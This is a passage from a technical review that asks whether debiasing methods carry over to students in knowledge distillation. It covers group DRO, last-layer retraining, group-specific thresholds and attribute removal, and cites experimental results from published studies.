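Lee and Lee distilled a BERT teacher, trained with group DRO on MultiNLI, into DistilBERT, which has half as many layers. At α = 0.5, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% for the teacher to 46.2% for the student. They present this as a case of distillation producing a biased student, but the student also lost much of its general ability. Its average accuracy was 57.5%, compared with the teacher's 80.3%, on a task where guessing gets a third of the answers right.

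| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO teacher | 80.3% | 78.8% |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 57.5% | 46.2% |
| Student, soft labels only | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Small model, group DRO | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| Small model, ordinary training | 50.7% | 14.1% |

DistilBERT can score much higher than the low averages in the table. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports 82.2% on the task after ordinary fine-tuning. *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (Fasth and Singh, 2025) reports about 83% after distilling an ordinarily trained BERT into DistilBERT with a modified loss. Tiwari and colleagues used a group DRO teacher and upweighted examples that the student's early layers got confidently wrong, reaching 78.9% in the worst group and 80.1% on average. Since the network is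 large enough for the task, the low averages probably reflect a problem with how the small models trained.

That makes retention nearly meaningless here. By the usual formula, the student at α = 0.5 kept (46.2 − 14.1) / (78.8 − 14.1), or 50%, of the teacher's gain. But the 14.1% baseline comes from an ordinary model that had barely learned the task. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored about 66% in its worst group. If a properly trained DistilBERT scored near that, the distilled student would be well below the baseline and its retention would be negative.

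The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is a little more informative. It is 1.5 points for the teacher, 11.3 for the student at α = 0.5 and 36.6 for the ordinary small model, which suggests that part of the correction transferred. This is uncertain, because a model that has learned little can have a small gap by doing badly on every group. Measuring how much debiasing is lost in distillation on MultiNLI would require repeating the experiment with small models that reach at least 80% average accuracy.

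### Replications

No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison between group DRO and JTT teachers. Tiwari and colleagues report results for plain distillation from group DRO teachers on the same four datasets, but they evidently reused Lee and Lee's scores, since the figures match to the last digit, including the spreads between runs.

Among recent work, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to testing teachers trained this way, because it includes per-sample gradient sampling, a method similar to JTT. However, its published averages don't show how much of the debiasing from gradient sampling the student retains. Fasth and Singh used a teacher that had not been debiased.

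Group DRO is still a sensible method to use in a replication. The 2026 reproducibility study found that it improved biased models by a fairly consistent margin across datasets, though by less than expected for such a prominent method. A useful replication would train several teachers with each method, match them on worst-group accuracy before distilling, and publish each group's training loss alongside the students' scores. Matching matters most, because Lee and Lee's two teachers on CelebA were already 13.5 points apart before distillation.

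## Teachers corrected at the last layer or at the decision

Unlike group DRO and JTT, last-layer retraining and group-specific thresholds leave most of the network unchanged after ordinary training. The last layer produces the soft labels, so they can pass its correction on to the student, but they can't pass on the thresholds, which developers apply afterwards.

### Why retraining one layer works

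In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ordinary networks usually learn the core feature but give the spurious one too much weight in the last layer. Their method, last-layer retraining, aims to correct that weighting.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away its last layer and freeze the rest.
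3. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group, chosen at random.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features by logistic regression, with a penalty that drops irrelevant features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on images with and without the backgrounds to check that the models had learned the core feature.

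| Training images | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never trained on birds against mismatched backgrounds, yet it recognised birds almost as well as the others with the background removed. All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the bird features. But networks without pretraining gave similar results on composite images with an easy digit in the top half as the spurious feature and a harder picture below as the core feature. Even when the digit predicted the label perfectly and worst-group accuracy was 0%, a new linear layer could recover the core feature if the lower picture was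 another digit or a garment. It couldn't do so reliably when the task was to tell cars from trucks.

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Those scores are close to group DRO's, and the method needs group labels only for a small validation set. On MultiNLI it reached 74.7%, 3 points below group DRO.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state of the art for group robustness. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined it on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. A teacher corrected this way may therefore still rely on the background a little, and its student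 can copy that reliance.

### What the student can see of the correction

If a student learns only from soft labels, the effect of correcting its teacher depends on how much the correction changes the teacher's outputs on the transfer set, not on where in the teacher the correction is made.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds a network's logits are roughly the sum of contributions from the bird and the background. Suppose before retraining the bird adds 2 to the score for the right class, and the background adds 3 if it matches and subtracts 3 if it doesn't. After retraining, the bird adds 3 and the background adds or subtracts 0.5. These invented numbers give the following probabilities for "waterbird".

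| | Waterbird on water, τ = 1 | Waterbird on land, τ = 1 | Waterbird on water, τ = 4 | Waterbird on land, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| After retraining | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At τ = 1, nearly all the evidence of the correction is in the few mismatched images, but at τ = 4 some of it is also in the typical images.

This would fail if the teacher's features had collapsed, so that all training waterbirds had practically the same features regardless of background. A new last layer would then have to give them all the same output, and the soft labels on the training images would not reflect the correction. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for this collapse on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI and did not find it, even after training for more than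 three times the usual number of steps.

Last-layer retraining does not change the teacher's features, so a student trained to match only the features, and not the outputs, would learn the same thing from a corrected teacher as from an uncorrected one. It would have to get the correction another way, for example by reusing the teacher's last layer, as Lee and Lee's method does.

### Ten retrained teachers and one small student

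Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, ran the most direct test of this kind of teacher. They trained ResNet-50s in the ordinary way from different random seeds, then retrained each model's last layer on group-balanced batches from half of the validation set. They trained a ResNet-18 student, without true labels, on the average of ten teachers' probabilities, softened at temperature τ = 4. For CivilComments, they used BERT teachers and a DistilBERT student. The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over three seeds.

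| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 65.6% | 37.5% | 75.9% |
| Retrained teacher | 90.9% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary small model | 54.1% | 32.3% | 75.5% |
| Small model with its own last layer retrained | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |
| Student of ordinary teachers | 46.4% | 28.8% | 74.7% |
| Student of retrained teachers | 82.9% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

On the two image datasets, the correction clearly passes through soft labels, with retention of 78% on Waterbirds and 88% on CelebA. The fifth row is a control that most studies lack, and it makes the result look even better. Replacing ordinary teachers with retrained ones raised the teachers' worst-group accuracy by 25 points on Waterbirds and the student's by 37. On CelebA the gains were 53 and 55 points. The student of retrained teachers trails them by 8 points on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA, but the student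 of ordinary teachers trailed its own by 19 and 9. The shortfall therefore seems to come from distilling into a smaller network in general, not from a weakness of last-layer corrections. The comparison is rough, since a point is harder to gain near 90% than near 50%.

Lee and Lee's results with group DRO teachers are consistent with this. With the same pair of networks and temperature, their students scored 84.9% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, close to the figures here, although group DRO trains every layer.

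*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* cites Kenfack and colleagues as evidence that distillation harms minority groups. The citation is accurate for ordinary teachers, whose students did worse than the small model trained without a teacher. With retrained teachers, the student did far better than the ordinary small model on Waterbirds and CelebA, but 0.5 points worse on CivilComments. It also did worse than the small model with its own last layer retrained, by 3.8 points on Waterbirds, 5.5 on CelebA and 1.5 on CivilComments. That small model was retrained without a teacher, using the same kind of group-labelled data as the teachers.

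The CelebA margin is the least secure. In a separate run with five teachers instead of ten, plain averaging scored 87.5% rather than 83.4%. Measured against that score, the small model's lead would shrink to 1.4 points, a difference of two or three photographs of blond men. Kenfack and colleagues report that students generally improve with more teachers, so the lower score with ten is hard to explain.

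On CivilComments, retraining lowered the teachers' average accuracy from 90.0% to 85.9%, but their student averaged 90.8%. It is odd that the student beat its teachers by five points, because nothing in the loss pushed it towards the true labels. Its scores nearly match those of a student taught by ordinary teachers, as though the retrained layers had no effect. The retrained teachers were also only 2.4 points ahead of the ordinary small model in the worst group, so this dataset provides very little evidence about whether students retain their teachers' gains.

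All of these students learned from at least five teachers. Cheng and colleagues include single teachers with retrained last layers in their benchmark, but they also debias the students and don't report separate figures for this method. There is still no clean test of a single retrained teacher with a student distilled without debiasing.

### Students as large as their teachers

When Kenfack and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the student, the gap between student and teachers nearly closed. With plain averaging, the student scored 90.2% on Waterbirds, against 90.9% for the teachers, and 88.3% on CelebA. The retrained ResNet-50's CelebA score is 90.1% in one table and 88.2% in another, with the same standard deviation, so one is probably a misprint. Depending on which is correct, the student either came close to its teachers on CelebA or matched them.

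Kenfack and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-18's limited capacity causes the loss. This agrees with the least-squares calculation, in which a student that computes the core feature less accurately relies more on the background. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-18 reached 86.7% on Waterbirds when they retrained its own last layer, so its features were good enough for a better result than distillation gave. The larger student's starting weights may also have helped it. Teachers and students all began from ImageNet weights, so a ResNet-50 student probably started from the same weights as its teachers, and Stanton and colleagues found that starting close to the teacher makes imitation much easier.

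They also suggest that the student learns to give the spurious feature less weight in its last layer, as the teachers do, but they didn't test this. The student might instead have learned fewer background features. Retraining the distilled student's last layer would help distinguish these explanations, because a large further gain would mean that the student still had useful features it was weighting badly.

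### Weighting the teachers

Averaging works poorly when only some of the teachers are debiased. In the earlier example of the waterbird on land, at τ = 1, if one teacher of five is retrained and gives 0.92 while the other four give 0.27, the average is 0.40 and the student learns the wrong answer. With two retrained teachers, the average is 0.53. In experiments with five teachers, Kenfack and colleagues found that the student's worst-group accuracy rose with the share of retrained teachers.

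Their own method gives each teacher a weight on each image by comparing it with a deliberately uncorrected model, called the biased model. For image x, teacher t gets the weight

W_t(x) = 1 − ⟨g_t, g_b⟩

where g_t is the gradient of the student's distillation loss with respect to teacher t, g_b is the same for the biased model, and both have been scaled to length 1. The product is 1 when the two would push the student in the same direction and −1 when they would push it in opposite directions. The weight is therefore 0 for a teacher that agrees with the biased model and 2 for one that opposes it. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the equation and the algorithm agree with each other.) The student then trains on the weighted average of the teachers' losses.

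All three datasets have two classes, which simplifies the equation in a way that Kenfack and colleagues don't mention. The gradient for one image is (q − p) times a vector that depends only on the student and the image, where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. Scaling this gradient to length 1 keeps only the sign of q − p. A teacher's weight is therefore 2 when the student's probability lies between the teacher's and the biased model's, and 0 otherwise.

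Suppose the student, at τ = 4, gives 0.5 to the waterbird on land. The biased model's 0.44 would pull the student down and a retrained teacher's 0.65 would pull it up, so the teacher gets weight. If the student gives 0.6 to the waterbird on water, the biased model's 0.78 and the teacher's 0.71 both pull it up, so the teacher gets no weight. When no teacher gets weight, the formula divides zero by zero, a case the published algorithm doesn't cover. If the code skips such images, training will concentrate on those where the corrected and uncorrected models pull the student in opposite directions. The method would then work partly by reweighting examples, much like JTT, as well as by choosing between teachers.

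The method works better than averaging. With ten retrained teachers, the ResNet-18 reached 87.9% on Waterbirds and 91.9% on CelebA, and the ResNet-50 reached 91.1% and 91.9%. When only one teacher in five was debiased, the method kept worst-group accuracy much higher than averaging did. Using the gradients at their original lengths lowered the scores by 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA. The architecture of the biased model made little difference.

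The student beats a small model with a retrained last layer by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA, but trails it by 0.6 points on CivilComments. The retrained model's scores have standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.9 points on the two image datasets, so it isn't clear that the student is better. The method also requires ten teachers and a separate gradient for each of them on each image.

### Thresholds that differ by group

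Using a different decision threshold for each group can equalise their approval rates. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove that, for a model with the correct probabilities, this is the most accurate way to satisfy a limit on the demographic parity gap. Closing the gap requires changing some decisions, and changing those nearest each group's threshold reduces accuracy the least.

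Researchers are still developing these methods. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) randomise between group-wise thresholds to approximately satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

A developer who distils the teacher's probabilities has to apply thresholds again to the student. The developer can instead train the student on the teacher's final decisions. If the student also receives the protected attribute, it can learn the thresholding rule. Often the student can't receive the attribute, because the law forbids using it or nobody records it when the model is in use.

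Suppose a bank's teacher scores 100 women and 100 men.

| Teacher's score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| Below 0.4 | 50 | 30 |

A single cut-off at either 0.4 or 0.6 leaves a 20-point gap between the approval rates of women and men. The corrected teacher approves women above 0.4 and men above 0.6, so it approves 50 of each. The student receives every input to the score but not the applicant's sex. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the teacher approves every woman and rejects every man, so the student's best imitation is to output the probability that the applicant is a woman. It can only estimate this probability from correlated features, such as occupation.

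If there is one such feature, then at a cut-off of one half the student approves the people in the middle band who have it and rejects those who don't.

| Women with the feature | Men with the feature | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 42 | 58 | 16 points |
| 80% | 20% | 46 | 54 | 8 points |
| 95% | 5% | 49 | 51 | 2 points |
| 100% | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 points |

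If the feature is equally common in both sexes, the student cannot use it to infer sex, and the full 20-point gap returns. In the 80% row, the student's decisions differ from the teacher's for 4% of women and 4% of men, and its 8-point gap is the largest the parity bound allows.

Some individuals also do worse in ways the gap doesn't measure. A woman who scores 0.58 but lacks the feature is rejected, while one who scores 0.42 and has it is approved. Randomised thresholds cause a further problem. If the teacher approves 30% of a set of people at random, the student will learn to output about 0.3 for each of them, and a cut-off of 0.5 will then reject them all.

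### Evidence from models that cannot see the attribute

There seems to be no published test of group-specific thresholds under distillation. The closest evidence comes from Lipton and colleagues, who studied models that use the protected attribute in training but not in prediction. A student trained on the decisions of a teacher that uses the attribute fits this description.

In one experiment, simulated employers had hired purely on work experience. Men tended to have more experience, and women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates between the sexes without taking sex as an input did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with over 12 years' experience whom the employers would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

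They found a milder version in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate discrimination. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Five of the 43 students who lost their places under the constrained method were women, and all five resembled male applicants on their other features. On the UCI income data, the method left women's rate of positive predictions at 29% of men's, while group thresholds with the same overall accuracy raised it to 53%.

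That might be a fault of their method, but theory suggests the pattern is general. Divol and Gaucher (2024) show in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that, for demographic parity between two groups, even the best possible predictor without the attribute relies on an estimate of it. In general, that predictor doesn't keep people within a group in order of merit, whereas the best predictor with the attribute does. Hiding the attribute may not solve the legal problem either. Lipton and colleagues argue that a model that can fully reconstruct the attribute from other features should be as legally suspect as one that takes it as an input.

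In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) train a teacher on information that the student will lack, such as an oncologist's report on a biopsy image. They do this to help the student learn from fewer examples rather than to correct bias. Their analysis includes an error term, which more data doesn't shrink, for the part of the teacher's behaviour that the student cannot represent. When a teacher applies group thresholds, the correction is the part that the student cannot represent.

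A direct test would take little compute. It would involve training two students on the same teacher's corrected decisions, one with the attribute as an input and one without it. Their parity gaps could then be compared with that of a third student, distilled from the teacher's uncorrected probabilities and given its own thresholds.

### Correcting the finished student

A developer with some group-labelled data can apply either kind of correction to the student after distillation. Refitting a ResNet-18's last layer is a logistic regression that takes little computation. Kenfack and colleagues did this only for small models trained without a teacher, so nobody yet knows whether distilled features would do better than the 86.7% and 88.9% those models reached.

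The balance of the data used to refit the last layer matters more than the refitting itself. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the training and the held-out sets. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When the proportions were the same, it did no better than ordinary training on all the data. Perfect balance isn't always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, so several ratios are worth trying on validation data.

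A developer who has no group labels can give more weight to examples the model gets wrong. In automatic feature reweighting, an example's weight is proportional to exp(−γp), adjusted for class size, where p is the model's probability for the right class. At γ = 4, an image with p = 0.27 counts about 18 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.99. Hill and colleagues analyse this method and attribute its success to the better group balance these weights create.

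Thresholds also need refitting, because a student can rank people exactly as its teacher does and still be less confident. If the student's logits were half the teacher's, then using the teacher's thresholds of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men on the student would be equivalent to using 0.31 and 0.69 on the teacher, and the student would overcorrect.

If the attribute is unavailable when the student is in use, a developer can train a small correction model to adjust the student's scores. *FRAPPE* (2023) and *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) both propose methods that need the attribute only in training. These corrections still depend on how well the input reveals the group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compared versions with and without the attribute, and in most cases the version with it was fairer because it identified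 groups more accurately. A developer can first train a classifier to predict the attribute from the student's inputs. If the classifier barely beats chance, the correction model will have little information about the group unless it is given the attribute.

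## Teachers from which the protected attribute was removed

Some debiasing methods try to remove information about a protected attribute, such as gender, from a model's features. A student trained only on such a teacher's outputs may treat groups as evenly as the teacher does, but the distillation loss doesn't prevent the student's own features from encoding gender. No published experiment seems to have measured how much information about the attribute the student's features contain.

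### How adversarial removal works

Adversarial removal trains three networks together. The encoder h turns an input x into features, the task head c predicts the label y from those features, and the adversary a tries to predict the protected attribute z from the same features. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the standard version, which repeats these steps:

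1. The encoder computes features for a batch of inputs.
2. The task head predicts the label and the adversary predicts the attribute, each with its own cross-entropy loss.
3. The task head and the adversary each adjust their weights to lower their own loss.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss.

After training, the developer discards the adversary. Written as objectives, with λ setting the strength of the removal, the steps are

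adversary: min over a of L(a(h(x)), z)

encoder and task head: min over h and c of L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(a(h(x)), z)

A gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Suppose raising one encoder weight slightly would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. At λ = 1, training lowers the weight because the adversary's term, 0.5, outweighs the task's 0.2, but at λ = 0.2 the adversary's term shrinks to 0.1 and training raises the weight.

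Completely removing the protected attribute can reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of 500 women and 500 men, 40% of the women and 4% of the men were blond. A classifier with no information about gender has to label the same share of each group blond, so it misclassifies at least 180 of the 1,000 people.

### What a new attacker can still read

The encoder only has to prevent the adversary it trained against from predicting the attribute, so that adversary's failure doesn't prove the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg therefore froze each trained encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's features. They say the attribute has leaked if the attacker predicts it better than chance.

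The inputs were tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it mentioned another user. The data were balanced so that chance was 50% for every task and attribute. The race labels were inferred partly from dialect. On the emoji task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 epochs, while a new attacker with the same architecture, using the same data, reached 56.0%.

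| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, before and after removal | Attacker's accuracy, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

Removal cut the attacker's advantage over chance by more than half in the first row, but by only about a sixth for gender. Stronger adversaries helped somewhat, though no setting worked best in every case. Training against five adversaries at once cut the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8% in the emoji task, but with ten, the model failed to learn the main task.

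Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, notes that Barrett and colleagues challenged these conclusions in 2019. For race and emojis, at least, the leak extended beyond the original sample. The attacker did better, at 59.7%, on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found similar leakage from images. An attacker could predict race from a gender classifier's features with 62.2% accuracy, against 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Adversarial removal lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.3%. They then trained another network to translate the resulting features into those of a model trained without adversarial removal, and the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.4%.

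### Erasure by projection

Projection methods edit the features of a finished model. The simplest finds the direction in which the groups' average features differ and removes it. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the features x become

x − (x · u) u

In an invented example with two features, women average (3, 1) and men average (1, −1). The difference is (2, 2), and the projection that removes this direction turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

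| Person | Features before | Features after |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Second woman | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| First man | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Second man | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |

Before the projection, a cut-off of 2.5 on the first feature separates the women from the men. After it, both groups have the same average, (1, −1). *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes equal averages as a condition for linear erasure, and the best logistic regression can now do is give everyone even odds. But a rule with two cut-offs still works if it classifies anyone whose first feature is between 0.5 and 1.5 as a man.

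Johansson found another kind of trace. If the first woman is left out, the remaining woman is at (2, −2), so the one left out is closer to the men's average than to the women's. Johansson proved that whenever the projection removes the difference in averages, a classifier that assigns each example to the nearest group average, calculated without that example, puts it in the wrong group or on the boundary. In experiments with a related method on product reviews, classifiers scored far below chance. An algorithm that grouped dissimilar examples often recovered the original labels perfectly, especially when there were many more features than examples.

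This trace arises from fitting the projection to the same examples it then transforms. Johansson considers it mostly harmless if the features are used only to train a model. But it matters for testing, because an attacker's score well below 50% could be mistaken for excellent removal. Developers should test a projected teacher on examples they did not use to fit the projection.

### Removing nonlinear traces

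Saillenfest and Lemberger learn a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. In the example above, this would remove the one remaining direction and leave nothing. Real networks have more features, but they can still lose a lot of accuracy. The method was tested on Bias in Bios, a set of online biographies used to predict occupation. A nonlinear attacker could predict gender from BERT's features with 99.4% accuracy. After a projection that kept 150 dimensions, this fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on occupations fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

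Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduced attackers' accuracy to about chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points higher. Their method trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when the features and the attribute are statistically independent. Full erasure lowered accuracy on the main task less when the features came from more capable language models, and more when the attribute and the label were strongly correlated in the data.

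The two papers report different results for the earlier methods. On the same biographies, with features from BERT, an attacker still scored about 3 points above chance after the best earlier method was applied in Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, and 8 points above in Akbari and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Akbari and colleagues try several attackers and report the most successful. Any leakage score is only a lower limit, since a better attacker might predict the protected attribute more accurately.

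### Even outputs and unreadable features

A teacher debiased in this way could pass on to its student both predictions that are even across groups and features from which an attacker can't read the attribute. Removing the attribute completely from the features guarantees equal rates of positive predictions across groups. But the rates can also be equal when the features still contain the attribute, because the last layer may ignore it.

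Output matching directly affects only the student's predictions. For each input, the gradient of the soft-label loss with respect to the student's logits is proportional to q − p, where q is the student's softened probabilities and p is the teacher's. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) notes that this gradient is linear in the teacher's probabilities. The teacher influences the student only through this difference, so two students with the same outputs have the same loss even if their features differ.

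A student trained to match its teacher's probabilities can still encode the protected attribute in its features. The last layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features, and with two classes the student's probabilities depend on a single weighted sum of them. The features can vary in 511 other directions without changing the loss. Suppose one feature carries the evidence for blond hair and another is +1 for women and −1 for men. If the last layer gives the second feature a weight of zero, the student can exactly match a teacher that treats women and men alike, while an attacker can read gender from the student's features with 100% accuracy. Once the student matches the teacher, the gradient of the distillation loss is zero, so further distillation won't remove the gender feature.

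A pretrained student may well start with features that reveal the protected attribute. Elazar and Goldberg predicted race with 84.7% accuracy from the features of DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. A student that starts from random weights can also learn such features. Song and Shmatikov trained small gender classifiers from scratch on faces of a single race. An attacker could use the classifiers' features to tell four races apart with 61–62% accuracy, almost as well as when the classifier had trained on all four.

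The even predictions are more likely to survive, because output matching directly trains the student to reproduce them, though a weak student may still use the attribute as a shortcut. In the experiment by Ojha and colleagues, students became insensitive to colour, but the researchers measured this by comparing predictions. The result is therefore no evidence that students also inherit the teacher's features, and the students' features may still have contained plenty of information about colour.

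If removal is incomplete, the student can also inherit the teacher's remaining bias. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the student might amplify this bias, though the only feature-based method they tested was kernel whitening.

Predictions that are even across groups are enough for a developer who will use only the student's decisions. Other teams that reuse the student's features or refit its last layer could unintentionally bring the attribute back into use. Preventing that requires a constraint on the student's own features, such as a penalty during distillation.

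### A student with two teachers

Li, Feng and colleagues (2023) did distil from an adversarially trained teacher in *Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation Framework for Multi-domain Fake News Detection*, but they used a loss designed for the purpose. Their main dataset consists of Chinese social media posts on nine subjects, which they call domains. About 76% of the disaster posts are fake, compared with 27% of the finance posts, so a detector can use the subject as a shortcut.

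The student learns from three sources:

- The first teacher has the same architecture as the student and trains against an adversary that tries to identify the domain. The student matches the pattern of squared distances between posts in this teacher's features, ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖².
- The second teacher is a strong detector with no debiasing. The student matches its soft labels.
- The true labels provide an ordinary classification loss.

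After each epoch, an algorithm rebalances the two teachers according to changes in the student's performance and bias. The table shows the results for two student architectures when Li and colleagues left out parts of this procedure. The bias score adds up how far each domain's false positive and false negative rates are from the overall rates, so lower is better.

| Training | F1, TextCNN | Bias, TextCNN | F1, BiGRU | Bias, BiGRU |
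|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.914 | 1.122 | 0.900 | 1.108 |
| Adversarial (the first teacher) | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.874 | 0.796 |
| Distilled from the first teacher only | 0.911 | 0.779 | 0.898 | 0.869 |
| Distilled from the second teacher only | 0.919 | 1.099 | 0.913 | 0.969 |
| Both teachers, no rebalancing | 0.921 | 0.951 | 0.913 | 0.861 |
| Both teachers, with rebalancing | 0.929 | 0.748 | 0.914 | 0.763 |

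With the first teacher alone, both students kept 77% of its reduction in bias and recovered most of the F1 score lost to adversarial training. Adding the second teacher without rebalancing made the TextCNN more biased again. Li and colleagues think the student was then learning mostly from the second teacher.

These results are little evidence of how plain distillation behaves, because matching distances constrains the student's features in a way that matching outputs does not. The first teacher is also no larger than the student, so its results don't show whether the correction would persist after compression into a smaller network.

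They also don't show whether the domain became unreadable. Li and colleagues plot the features with t-SNE, a method that projects them into two dimensions. In these plots, the adversarial teacher's domains look more separated than the ordinary network's, although successful removal should make them less separated. The final student's domains look more mixed. The plots don't measure leakage, because t-SNE can distort distances, but they suggest that a model's errors can become more even across domains while its features still reveal the domain.

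Feature matching also kept the gap small in face verification, where a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Distill and De-bias*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) trained a teacher on male faces and a first student to imitate its features on female faces. They then trained a second student on all the faces while it imitated the first student. The table compares the networks at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

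| Network | True positive rate | Gap between male and female pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4% | 3.2 points |
| Adversarial removal | 86.9% | 1.1 points |
| First student | 83.0% | 1.0 points |
| Second student | 88.0% | 0.9 points |

The second student kept the first one's small gap while making fewer errors. But it started from the first student's weights, which makes imitation much easier. Neither student learned from an adversarially debiased teacher, and here too, the gaps don't measure how easily an attacker could infer gender from the features.

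### Evidence from unlearning

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model, offers a clearer test of what remains in a model after it is trained to match another model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

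Both students closely matched the oracle. But when Lee and colleagues trained them further on Korean text, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned the language quickly. The other student learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never been trained on Korean. The results were similar when the capability to be removed was multiplication and division. Models that behave almost identically can therefore differ greatly in what they retain internally.

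The next experiment replaced the oracle with models that had undergone standard unlearning, which were distilled into randomly initialised students of the same architecture. The students relearned the lost ability much more slowly than their teachers. The benefit was smaller when the teacher's unlearning was poor. In arithmetic, the weakest teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still had 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

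The student can also start from partly random weights. Lee and colleagues mixed noise into a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then distilled the original unlearned model into that copy. More noise made relearning slower, but restoring the wanted abilities generally took more training.

The student's starting weights matter when the aim is to remove a protected attribute. If a developer distils a debiased teacher into a pretrained DistilBERT, the student may retain what it already encodes about gender, just as it retained Korean. A student that starts from random weights doesn't inherit those features, but it loses the benefits of pretraining.

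But starting the student from random weights should protect less well against attribute leakage than against relearning. Knowing Korean does little to help a student imitate a teacher that can't use it. A person's gender or dialect, however, is often visible in the input and can be closely connected to features the main task needs, so a student may learn to represent it from scratch, as Song and Shmatikov's classifiers did with race. A student could also do well on a relearning test and badly on a leakage test, because the first measures how quickly a model acquires an ability when its weights change and the second measures what an attacker can read from fixed features.

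### A direct test of leakage

The missing experiment would measure attribute leakage before and after plain distillation of an adversarially debiased teacher. Existing work on leaks from students addresses a different question. For example, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) try in *Leaky Students* to detect which records a teacher received during distillation, not which group a person belongs to.

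Elazar and Goldberg's tweets would be a good place to start, because their leakage scores provide a reference point. The experiment would need these steps:

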